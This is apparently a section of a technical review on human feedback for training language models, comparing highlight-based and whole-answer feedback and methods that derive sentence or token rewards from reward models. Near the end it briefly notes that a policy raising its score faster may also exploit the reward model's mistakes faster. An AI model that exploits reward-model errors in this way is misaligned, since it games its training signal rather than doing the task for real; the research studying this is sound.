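### Confident wording and other biases

Annotators can also agree on a wrong judgment. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 outputs, most of them from language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had supplied had much smaller effects.

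An overall judgement may therefore contain little information about whether an answer is true. People may not mind factual errors much, or they may not notice them. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports the latter explanation. They used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers whether each output contained errors, and themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

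The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer in the cautious outputs. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so one might have expected tone to matter less.

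The assertiveness of a model's wording is a poor guide to its internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between the two, with assertiveness scored by another model. Those scores correlated reasonably well (0.55) with people's impressions of assertiveness.

This bias is a problem for highlights as well as comparisons. The crowdworkers missed errors in assertive outputs even though they were answering a separate, direct question about factual errors. But they did not have to locate the errors. Having to point to a false sentence might make people check each statement, but Hosking and colleagues did not test that.

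They did find that people have trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, they paired some outputs with answers the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly called the misplaced answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which shouldn't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that annotators form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgments. If so, an annotator who dislikes an answer might also highlight more of its sentences as false.

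Going through the list of errors first also changed people's overall scores, which followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted passages and ticked reasons as well as comparing the answers, so their comparisons may depend more on the listed reasons than comparisons from people who only choose between two answers.

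### Comparing claims, and comparing longer lists

Researchers can also help annotators examine the parts of an answer while still asking only for a comparison. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which GPT-4 splits two answers into short claims. The interface fades claims that are less relevant to the question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. Each of 160 participants made five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one.

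The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in Anthropic's dataset of human feedback. Accuracy rose from 61.6 to 66.3 percent, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out participants who had been fully certain of their choices.

A gain of 4.7 points is more useful than it sounds, because guessing would already give 50 percent. If people's mistakes are independent, a developer would need almost twice as many ordinary comparisons to identify the recorded preference with the same confidence. But the study used only ten pairs of answers. The recorded preference is also a human judgement that may be wrong, so the interface increased agreement with that judgement but did not necessarily help people choose the better answer.

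The annotators' choices may also partly reflect which claims the software treats as important. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the full text available. In a smaller study with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7 percent with the full interface, 65.7 percent without the links and about 63 percent without the fading. Each figure is based on only 108 judgements, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

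It is less clear how many answers people can reliably compare at once, because none of these studies varied the number shown. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators two outputs at a time because they expected five to be mentally tiring, but they did not test this. They also cite an earlier project, RankME, which got the best agreement when people saw several outputs together and gave each an absolute score. That is a reason to show answers side by side, but it does not establish a limit on how many to show.

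### What no amount of care can add

However carefully an annotator works, a comparison doesn't record which parts of the outputs affected the judgement, or why. A tie is even less informative. Kreutzer and colleagues note in the 2018 study that someone with no preference between two translations may think both are excellent or both are useless.

To compare whole outputs, annotators must decide how much different faults matter. Raters in the same study said the hardest parts of scoring included weighing different types of error and judging long sentences with few but essential errors. Annotators who highlight passages don't have to weigh faults against each other, which may help make marking quick.

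Word-order errors, like omissions, are hard to mark with highlights. One system translated "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population" into German as "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara". Annotators could mark the wrong verb, "starb" ("died"), but not the wrong order of the last two words.

Longer answers have the same problem on a larger scale. Two paragraphs may contradict each other although either would be fine alone, or an explanation may use a term several sentences before defining it. An annotator can highlight one of the passages, but the mark then suggests that this passage is bad in itself. Shi and colleagues say that their claim-by-claim interface is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people who study the separate claims may never form an impression of the whole text. Annotators who compare complete answers can take all of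 this into account, provided they read both to the end.

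## Training experiments that set highlights against comparisons

Annotation time and agreement matter to a developer only because they affect the trained model. A few experiments have trained models on both kinds of feedback, or on local and whole-output versions of the same feedback. They use small models or small datasets, and nearly all change several variables at once.

### The same score, delivered sooner

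In the cleanest of these tests, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters, to continue prompts from the web without producing toxic text. The test used no highlights. The Perspective classifier supplied the reward in both versions, either as one score at the end of the text or as the change in score after each sentence. These changes add up to the final score, so the two versions differ only in when the reward arrives.

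| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over all test prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, so a low value suggests fluent writing. The sentence rewards reduced toxicity almost twice as much as the single reward did, with little effect on fluency. They also reduced it faster during training.

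Wu and colleagues chose settings for the two policies separately, searching the same range for both and picking settings that gave similar perplexity. The KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. A weaker penalty normally lowers toxicity and raises perplexity, as the researchers saw in their search. The policy with the weaker penalty did better on both measures, so the difference in penalties can't fully explain its advantage.

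PPO's $\lambda$, which controls how far back a reward's effect reaches, also differed. It was 0.99 for the single reward and 0.95 for the sentence rewards. In a text of 48 tokens, the maximum length, about 62 percent of an unexpected result at the last token reaches the first token at 0.99, but only 9 percent does at 0.95. A policy with one final reward needs the longer reach, but this spreads credit over more tokens that had nothing to do with the result. Sentence rewards probably helped partly by avoiding this, so using the same $\lambda$ for both policies would not necessarily have been fairer.

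The experiment is good evidence that earlier rewards help PPO when the local scores agree with the final one. It is weaker evidence about highlights, because people's marks are incomplete, sometimes wrong, and may not add up to anyone's overall judgement. The classifier that supplied the rewards also graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from text that the classifier scores too highly.

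### Error marks against preferences

The other experiment by Wu and colleagues used human feedback. The policy was T5-large, which also has fewer than a billion parameters and which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. For another 2,835 questions, the same group of workers either marked errors in one of the policy's answers or compared four answers, and the two tasks took about the same time per question. The researchers built the reward models on the same small language model and trained both policies with PPO.

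The comparisons gave 14,981 training pairs after the researchers dropped ties. The error marks gave labels for 15,438 clauses and 5,011 sentences, besides the completeness pairs built from workers' corrected answers.

Workers then judged the trained policies' answers to 200 new questions. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors, but training on error marks reduced them more. The policy trained on preferences wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model, while the one trained on error marks wrote slightly less. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, both policies named Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, but the preference-trained one then listed the years in which Meighen led his party.

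The classifiers' scores on the full test set show the same pattern. The factual classifier found no error in 74.9 percent of the starting model's sentences, 78.1 percent after training on preferences and 81.6 percent after training on error marks. The relevance classifier accepted 51.3, 48.2 and 51.3 percent of clauses, in the same order. These figures are biased towards the policy trained on error marks, because it was trained to score well on those same classifiers.

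Workers also compared the two policies' answers directly:

| Question | Error marks better | Tie | Preferences better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more complete? | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Which answer is better overall? | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

On completeness, the policy trained on error marks won 39 times and lost 19 times. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Overall, it won 61 times and lost 49 times, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. If 61 to 49 is the true ratio, an experiment would need roughly 1,200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

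The error marks clearly improved the qualities that people had marked, but it is much less clear that people liked the answers better. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors have little effect on overall scores. Still, the preference-trained policy did not do better on overall quality, even though its reward model had learned to predict it.

The policy trained on error marks also made fewer factual errors than a T5-large model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions, even though a person needs about 15 minutes to write each of those answers. The policy's answers were more complete than the fine-tuned model's in 22 percent of cases and less complete in 17 percent.

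### Reward models with different tasks

Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.8 percent for the factual classifier and 57.2 percent for the preference reward model. The two models have different tasks, so this gap does not show that highlights are much easier to learn from. The factual classifier decides whether a sentence contains an error. About 68 percent of its training sentences have none, so if new sentences have a similar mix, a classifier that always predicted "no error" would be right about 68 percent of the time. The preference model picks the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50 percent. The factual classifier is therefore about 10 points above its baseline, and the preference model is about 7 points above its own.

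The completeness model, which was right 70.9 percent of the time, is more comparable because it also chooses between two answers. But its labels came from an automatic rule, which, unlike people comparing whole answers, gives the same verdict every time. Wu and colleagues plausibly take the low figure for preferences as a sign that whole-answer judgements are more ambiguous and subjective than judgements of one quality.

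Still, 57.2 percent is low accuracy for a reward model. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72 percent of human choices, although they were much larger and judged different answers. The preference-trained policy in this experiment therefore learned from an inaccurate reward model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap without any highlights.

### When the rewards compete

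The policy trained on error marks had three rewards. The relevance reward rose quickly during the first 250 training steps and then declined. Completeness fell at first and recovered later, while factual accuracy improved throughout. Relevance and completeness conflict because including more of the source passages makes an answer more complete but also adds material irrelevant to the question.

Wu and colleagues trained further policies with one reward removed. The percentages and completeness scores below come from the reward models.

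| Reward removed | Average length | Relevant clauses | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.8 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 179.3 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Factual accuracy | 78.1 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Completeness | 93.9 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Answers to one question, about the cost of raising the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, show the effect on content. The source gives only a total of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. With all three rewards, the policy described the accident and gave the total along with what it covered. Without the relevance reward, it added dates from the salvage operation and gave the total twice. Without the factual reward, it answered directly but wrongly that raising the ship had cost $2 billion. Without the completeness reward, it gave the correct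 total but left out the accident.

In a separate set of runs, Wu and colleagues changed only the weight of the relevance reward. The average length was 110 at a weight of 0.2, 99 at 0.3 and 75 at 0.4. The reward formula may explain the drop. If the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses from the source, it gets 0.5 for factual accuracy and loses the relevance weight once for each clause. The net reward is 0.1 at a weight of 0.2, −0.1 at 0.3 and −0.3 at 0.4, so copying the sentence raises the total reward only at the lowest weight.

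Shorter answers also scored worse on factual accuracy. The share of sentences without a factual error fell from 86.0 percent at the lowest relevance weight to 76.0 percent at the highest. Wu and colleagues suggest that discouraging the policy from using the source passages causes more errors. That may be true, but some of the drop could occur because shorter answers contain fewer correct background sentences. More than 80 percent of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers to the question rather than in the surrounding background. An answer with one false sentence and three copied true ones is 75 percent correct, and deleting two of the copied sentences lowers that to 50 percent without adding an error. Counting errors per answer as well as per sentence would separate the two explanations.

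The weights also affect how training on error marks compares with training on preferences. On the automatic scores, the policy with the middle weight beat the preference-trained policy on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The policy with the highest weight scored lower than the preference-trained policy on factual accuracy and completeness, and the one with the lowest weight scored lower on relevance. The advantage of error marks in this experiment therefore depends on a weight that people's highlights did not determine. Developers can change the weights to get shorter or fuller answers without collecting new annotations.

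### Training on rewritten passages

CH-Wang and colleagues ran their 2025 test on a much more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on the improvement chains made from annotators' highlights and, for comparison, on ordinary human choices between two of its answers.

They report the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The ratings come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the head-to-head judgements, with a different scale for the scores. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that people prefer an answer from $i$ is

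$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the best model.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from best, 95% interval | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, by imitation | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
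| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of single edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The difference between ratings of 1634 and 1465 means that people would prefer the model trained on all the edits about 73 percent of the time. The interval for this difference runs from 4 to 247 points, or from about 51 to 81 percent. It is wide because the human evaluation used only 40 prompts and 263 judgements to rank seven models. The researchers calculated it by resampling the prompts with replacement 1,000 times and refitting the ratings each time. The evaluation by the model judge used 138 prompts and produced a narrower interval of 207 to 291 points, but it measures the judge's preferences rather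 than people's.

The number of training pairs does not explain the advantage. The model still reached 1620 when trained on 277 randomly chosen edits, and training on all 1,303 added 14 points, which is well within the margin of error.

CH-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that marking one passage per answer could be enough. Training on first edits is a closer test, because each pair needs only one highlight per answer, and it led to a rating of just 1525. The first disliked passage may not be the most important one, and marking only the worst passage might work better. Sampled edits could also come late in a chain, after the rewriting model had already fixed other problems.

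The paper also reports that the rating improved from 1612 to 1634 for 9 percent more annotation time. But 1612 is the rating for full rewrites, which also depend on highlights, while ordinary comparisons have a rating of 1465.

Two differences in training could have affected the result. The models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the full rewrites, unlike the one trained on comparisons. Imitation alone left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377 compared with 1383, but it might still have prepared the model for the next stage. The loss functions also differed. The researchers tried four for each kind of data and kept the one that worked best on separate validation data, which was DPO for ordinary comparisons and a version of anchored preference optimization for everything else.

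Tuning the choice of loss is reasonable, but the choice matters a lot. DPO could fail completely on the single edits, so an experimenter who used it for both kinds of data might have concluded that highlights were useless.

A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on rewrites made without highlights. Llama might have improved its answers if simply asked to revise them, which could account for some of the gain. The experiment shows that highlights plus rewriting worked better than a few hundred comparisons, but not how much the highlights contributed. A few hundred is also very few for ordinary comparisons, which depend on averaging over many pairs, so the advantage could shrink with more data.

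### Corrections written by people

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked with a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. Human annotators corrected the false parts of about 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Each original answer and its corrected version formed a training pair.

The researchers changed DPO so that corrected tokens count more than unchanged ones. They replaced the log-probability of an answer with

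$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ was 5. In a 40-token answer with two corrected tokens, the correction's share of the total weight rises from 5 to 21 percent.

People checked the resulting models on 146 prompts and recorded how many answers contained a false description of any kind:

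| Training | Answers with a false description |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.7% |
| Existing question-answering data only | 65.1% |
| Corrected pairs, ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| Corrected pairs, extra weight on corrections | 55.5% |

Half the total improvement came from fine-tuning on existing human-labelled answers to questions about images, which involved no corrections. The corrected pairs account for most of the rest. The extra weight on the corrected tokens lowered the rate by another two percentage points, or three answers out of 146. This weighting reduced errors about position but increased errors about number.

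Location may still matter despite the small effect of the weighting, because ordinary DPO already learns from the location of a correction. Most of the text that the two versions share cancels out of the loss. Ordinary DPO worked here, although it could fail badly on CH-Wang and colleagues' edits. Yu and colleagues' higher $\beta$ (0.5 instead of 0.1) could be one reason, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to tell.

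Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranking labels from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. A model trained on only 200 corrections produced about as few false descriptions as the one trained on the rankings. The rankings came from different annotators and concerned different prompts and answers, so this elevenfold difference in the number of labels can't be credited to the type of label alone. Writing a correction also takes more work than picking an answer, and it supplies the right description as well as the location of the wrong one.

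Some methods label segments of an answer without supplying replacements for the bad ones. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a survey, describes one that trains on segments labelled accurate, inaccurate or analytical. Yu and colleagues object that such labels show a model what to avoid but not what to write instead. This objection is reasonable for DPO on fixed data, but weaker when the policy keeps producing new answers, because it can then find a better replacement by trial and error.

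*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) derives a reward for each token from minimal edits to answers. The trained model's win rate was up to 5.1 percent better than the baseline's with the same amount of training data. However, an edited answer contains more information than a comparison, so matching the amount of data does not match the amount of information.

### Marks with and without their location

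In their translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues trained on the same human marks with and without their positions. This is more useful for judging the value of location than training a model on comparisons, which they did not do.

The researchers fine-tuned a general English-to-German system on about 1,000 of its own translations of TED talks, in which annotators had marked the words that were wrong. In another version, they gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked in that sentence. They also tried marking half the words at random.

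The table compares the results with reference translations. TER is the amount of editing needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. METEOR measures overlap, as BLEU does, but also counts close matches such as synonyms.

| Training signal | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Human marks, one score per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
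| Human marks, errors ignored | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Human marks, errors penalized | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Full corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |

Even random marks lowered TER by 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the best use of human marks. Some of the improvement therefore comes simply from training the system on its own translations of similar talks. Human marks did significantly better than random ones, but random marking changed how many words were marked as well as which ones.

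Using one score per sentence, which removes the location of the marks, was only slightly worse than using the best version of the marks. That comparison slightly favors location, because the best version also penalized errors, which a sentence score between 0 and 1 cannot do. The version that ignored errors is a fairer comparison. Against that version, the sentence scores were 0.1 points worse on TER, 0.1 better on BLEU and 0.2 worse on METEOR.

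This is the most direct evidence against a large benefit from location, but it may not apply to long answers. A spoken sentence is short, so a single score for it is already fairly local. Giving one score to a ten-sentence answer would discard much more information about location. The measures may also miss real improvements, because a good translation can differ from the reference.

Kreutzer and colleagues therefore had three bilingual people compare 120 new translations with the starting system's. Excluding identical translations, 43 percent of the new translations were better and 36 percent were worse after training on marks, compared with 49 and 35 percent after training on full corrections. But corrections take about five times as long to make as marks, and training on a fifth of the corrections improved TER only to 57.9.

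### What else changed

The table lists what differed between the two sides of each test, apart from the quality of the result.

| Test | Location | Error category | Number of signals | New text | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Reward after each sentence | Same | More rewards, same total | None | KL penalty, $\lambda$ |
| Question answering | Marked errors | Added | One answer marked, four compared | Human corrections, used for completeness | KL penalty, $\lambda$, reward weights |
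| Improvement chains, equal pairs | Marked passages | Reasons added | Same | Written by the model | Starting model, loss |
| Translation, marks against sentence scores | Marked words | None | One weight per word or per sentence | None | Penalty for errors, in one version |
| Image descriptions, against rankings | Corrected segments | Both about false descriptions | Far fewer corrections | Written by people | Prompts, answers, annotators |

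Among the tests on human-labelled data, those where local feedback had the largest advantages also added replacement text or error categories. Only the toxicity and translation experiments come close to varying location alone, and their results conflict. The toxicity experiment tests whether delivering an already accurate reward earlier helps the policy, whereas the translation experiment has no reward model and applies the marks directly to the text that people read.

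The location of an error could help a reward model learn to recognize errors and help policy training target the tokens that need to change. An experiment that isolates the effect of location should test these two uses separately.

Annotators would mark every factual error in one answer to each question, without adding any other category or writing corrections. The researchers would train one reward model on the marked sentences. They would train another on only the number of errors in each answer, fitting sentence scores that add up to that number, much as Jia and colleagues' method recovers step rewards from totals. Each reward model would then train two policies, one with a reward after each sentence and one with the sum of the same rewards at the end:

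| | Reward after each sentence | Sum at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on marked sentences | Policy A | Policy B |
| Reward model trained on error counts | Policy C | Policy D |

Comparing A with B would show whether earlier rewards help the policy, as they did in the toxicity experiment. Comparing B with D would show whether the marks produce a better reward model. The two policies that share a reward model would get the same total reward for any given answer, so they would have the same incentive to write more, and the KL penalty would have the same strength. $\lambda$ should not be the same for all four, because a reward at the end needs a larger $\lambda$ to affect earlier tokens, but the researchers could give each policy the same number of trials to find a good value.

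Researchers could also train a reward model on the same number of marks, moved to random sentences within the same answer. If policies trained with this reward model did as well as A and B, the original location of the marks would have contributed nothing.

None of these policies uses comparisons, so another would be trained on choices between whole answers, made by the same annotators in the same number of hours. New annotators would then compare complete answers and count the errors in each, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. If the policies differ as little as Wu and colleagues' did in overall quality, 200 test questions would again be too few.

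Rewriting needs its own control, in which the model revises the same answers under three conditions: with the real highlights, with randomly placed highlights, and with only a general instruction to improve the text. Training the same starting model with the same loss on each set of revisions would show how much of CH-Wang and colleagues' gain depends on people having highlighted the right passages.

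## Training experiments with local rewards inferred by a model

A reward model processes every token of the gas answer to score it, so the model may contain information about which sentence lowered the score. If software can extract that information, developers might get a reward for every sentence or token from people's comparisons of whole answers, without paying anyone to highlight passages.

### Dividing a reward model's score

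*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token in computing its output. The method takes the last layer's weights at the point where the model produces the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the tokens the policy generated. If the score is $r$ and token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, the token earns $\alpha_t r$. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

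In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They blank out parts of the answer and score what is left. A part's Shapley value is how much it raises the score when added to the parts already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose the gas answer is split into two parts, its three true sentences and its false one, and the reward model scores the true sentences alone at 0.6, the false sentence alone at −0.1 and the full answer at 0.3. The false sentence changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by −0.3 if it is added last, so its value is the average, −0.2. The true sentences get the remaining 0.5. Scoring every combination of 40 separate tokens would take about a trillion scores, so Cao and colleagues often group tokens into phrases or sentences, and they use an approximation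 whose computation grows with the square of the number of parts.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage $A$. They first compute the reward model's gradient at each token, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in that token's numerical representation. From this they estimate how the score would change if each alternative token stood there instead. They then calculate $d_t$, the predicted effect on the score of making the chosen token more probable, and turn it into a new advantage:

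$$\tilde A_t = A\cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(A\,d_t/\tau\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the method spreads the weight. The softmax gives each token a positive share, and the shares add up to 1, so multiplying them by $T$ makes the weights average 1. If the flawed gas answer has a negative advantage, and lowering the probability of "Carbon" would raise the predicted score, that token gets a large weight.

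The table applies all three methods to the gas answer. The shares and weights are invented, and each sentence counts as one unit. The last column uses the advantage of −0.4 from the earlier GRPO example.

| Sentence | Attention share | Reward from attention | Shapley reward | Advantage with gradient weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen is first | 15% | 0.045 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Oxygen is second | 15% | 0.045 | 0.20 | −0.2 |
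| Carbon dioxide is third | 50% | 0.150 | −0.20 | −1.0 |
| Together about 99 percent | 20% | 0.060 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Total | 100% | 0.300 | 0.30 | −1.6 |

With attention, the false sentence gets the largest reward in the answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, because attention weights are never negative. That sign is arbitrary, since comparisons don't fix the score's zero point. If the reward model subtracted 1 from every score, the answer would score −0.7 and the false sentence would get the largest penalty, −0.35.

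Shapley rewards can differ in sign within one answer, but they too depend on the scores' zero point. Cao and colleagues set the value of an empty answer to zero, so adding 1 to all the other scores would raise the reward of each of the four sentences by 0.25. The false sentence would still have the lowest reward, but that reward would be positive, at 0.05. The gradient weights keep the sign of the answer's advantage, so training on a below-average answer makes its true sentences less probable too, though by less than the false one.

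Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both prove that their methods leave the best policy unchanged, as expected, since the shares of every answer add up to its original score. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that point on, and these shares depend on text that comes later. Suppose a method spreads the score evenly over four sentences. A correct answer that scores 0.8 gets 0.2 per sentence, and the flawed answer, which scores 0.3, gets 0.075. From the third sentence on, their rewards differ by only 0.25, although the error lowered the score by 0.5. The other 0.25 is in the rewards for the first two sentences, which PPO doesn't credit to "Carbon". Shapley rewards avoid this if the reward model values each sentence independently, since the whole loss then falls on the third sentence.

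*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that deriving token rewards directly from one score for the answer is "ill-posed", and that very fine divisions can amplify noise in the reward model. Its method replaces each sentence with several variants, records how the score changes, and uses a bargaining formula to assign each sentence a share of the score. A small network, trained together with the policy and without human judgements of tokens, then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. The sentence shares are always positive, so a false sentence still receives some reward when the answer's score is positive.

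### Results against a single final reward

The baseline in every experiment in the next table was PPO, with the reward model's score given at the end of the answer. Language models judged the results.

| How the method divides the score | Trained model and task | Judge | Wins against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | OpenLLaMA 7B, dialogue | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.3% |
| Shapley values | OpenLLaMA 7B, dialogue | GPT-4-turbo | 56.3% |
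| Shapley values | Pythia 1B, summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% |
| Sentences, then tokens | Gemma 2 9B, dialogue | GPT-4o-mini | About 53%, with 10.5% ties |

These are useful gains for methods that need no new annotation, but they don't show that the methods found the right tokens. Chan and colleagues also tried spreading the score evenly over all tokens, which adds no information about which tokens matter. In the dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 for the baseline, 6.44 with even spreading and 6.55 with attention, so even spreading achieved about 86 percent of the improvement seen with attention. The 69.3 percent win rate comes from a comparison with the baseline only, so it doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of giving rewards earlier.

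The location of the reward seems to have mattered more when Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Spreading the reward evenly scored 6.60, below the baseline's 7.21, while spreading it according to attention scored 8.32. The researchers used the same PPO settings for every method in a task and did not search extensively for better ones, so the baseline might have done better with settings suited to a single late reward.

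The size of the advantage also varies a lot between implementations. Cao and colleagues used the same base model, dataset and reward model for dialogue as Chan and colleagues. The Shapley version beat the attention version 54.9 percent of the time and the baseline 56.3 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that the attention version would beat the baseline only about 51 percent of the time, far below the 69.3 percent in the earlier experiment. Spreading rewards evenly also lowered the reward in their dialogue experiment, from 6.93 to 6.17, but raised it in the earlier one. The choice of judge could explain part of the difference in win rates but not this reversal.

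Chen and colleagues' comparisons suggest that both levels of their method contribute. The full version won 54.5 percent and lost 35.4 percent of its comparisons with a version that only divided the score among sentences. The version that varied rewards only among tokens was more prone to instability early in training, particularly with aggressive settings.

Hu and colleagues compared gradient weights with ordinary GRPO on two model families, starting from both lightly fine-tuned base models and official instruction-tuned ones. The average win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares each model's answers with reference answers, rose in all four cases. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 37.4 to 49.6 percent when training started from the base model, but only from 72.8 to 73.7 percent when it started from the instruction-tuned one, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 points between training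 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 9.7 to 12.6 percent with the base model and from 21.6 to 27.1 percent with the instruction-tuned one. Gradient weights increased total computing time by 5.7 to 9.1 percent.

They also ran a control that the other experiments lack, in which they shuffled each answer's weights among its tokens. This left the weights just as uneven but removed any connection with the text. The table gives win rates for the Qwen base model and includes two other ways of dividing credit.

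| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| Gradient weights | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Gradient weights, shuffled | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| Estimated effects of replacing tokens (P2T) | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| Score changes as the answer grows (RED) | 13.2% | 22.3% |

Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, which is good evidence that their positions mattered. The result for RED, in the last row, is more surprising, because a similar method had worked well before. RED rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text so far. Wu and colleagues had used the same idea, one sentence at a time, to reduce toxicity. One likely explanation for the difference is that their toxicity classifier could score any piece of text, while a reward model trained on complete answers has little basis for scoring half a sentence.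 Blanking out parts of an answer, as Cao and colleagues do, also requires scoring incomplete text, which they list as a limitation.

A policy that raises its score faster may also exploit the reward model's mistakes faster. Chan and colleagues did not see more of this exploitation than with the ordinary method, but they say they did not explore the issue fully.

### Reading token rewards from a DPO-trained model

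DPO offers a way to get token rewards without a separate reward model, because its formula for an answer's reward splits into one log-probability ratio per token:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+c(x)$$

Each term has a definite meaning. For the text so far, $s$, define

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

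This is a kind of average of the final rewards that the starting model would get if it continued from $s$, with extra weight on the good outcomes. The best policy multiplies the probability of each complete answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Adding up all the answers that begin with $s$ shows that the probability of writing $s$ changes by a factor proportional to $e^{V(s)/\beta}$. A token's probability is the probability of the text that includes it divided by the probability of the text before it. Therefore

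$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

So a token's reward is the amount by which choosing it improves or worsens the outlook for the answer.

Suppose that after the sentence about oxygen, the starting model writes "Carbon" 60 percent of the time, leading to a score of 0.3, and "Argon" 40 percent of the time, leading to 0.8. With $\beta=0.5$, the value $V$ before the choice is about 0.56. "Carbon" then gets a reward of about −0.26 and "Argon" 0.24, and the best policy writes "Carbon" only 36 percent of the time. The words "dioxide comes third" get about zero, because "Carbon" has already lowered the expected score. These rewards locate the error more precisely than a highlight over the whole false sentence.

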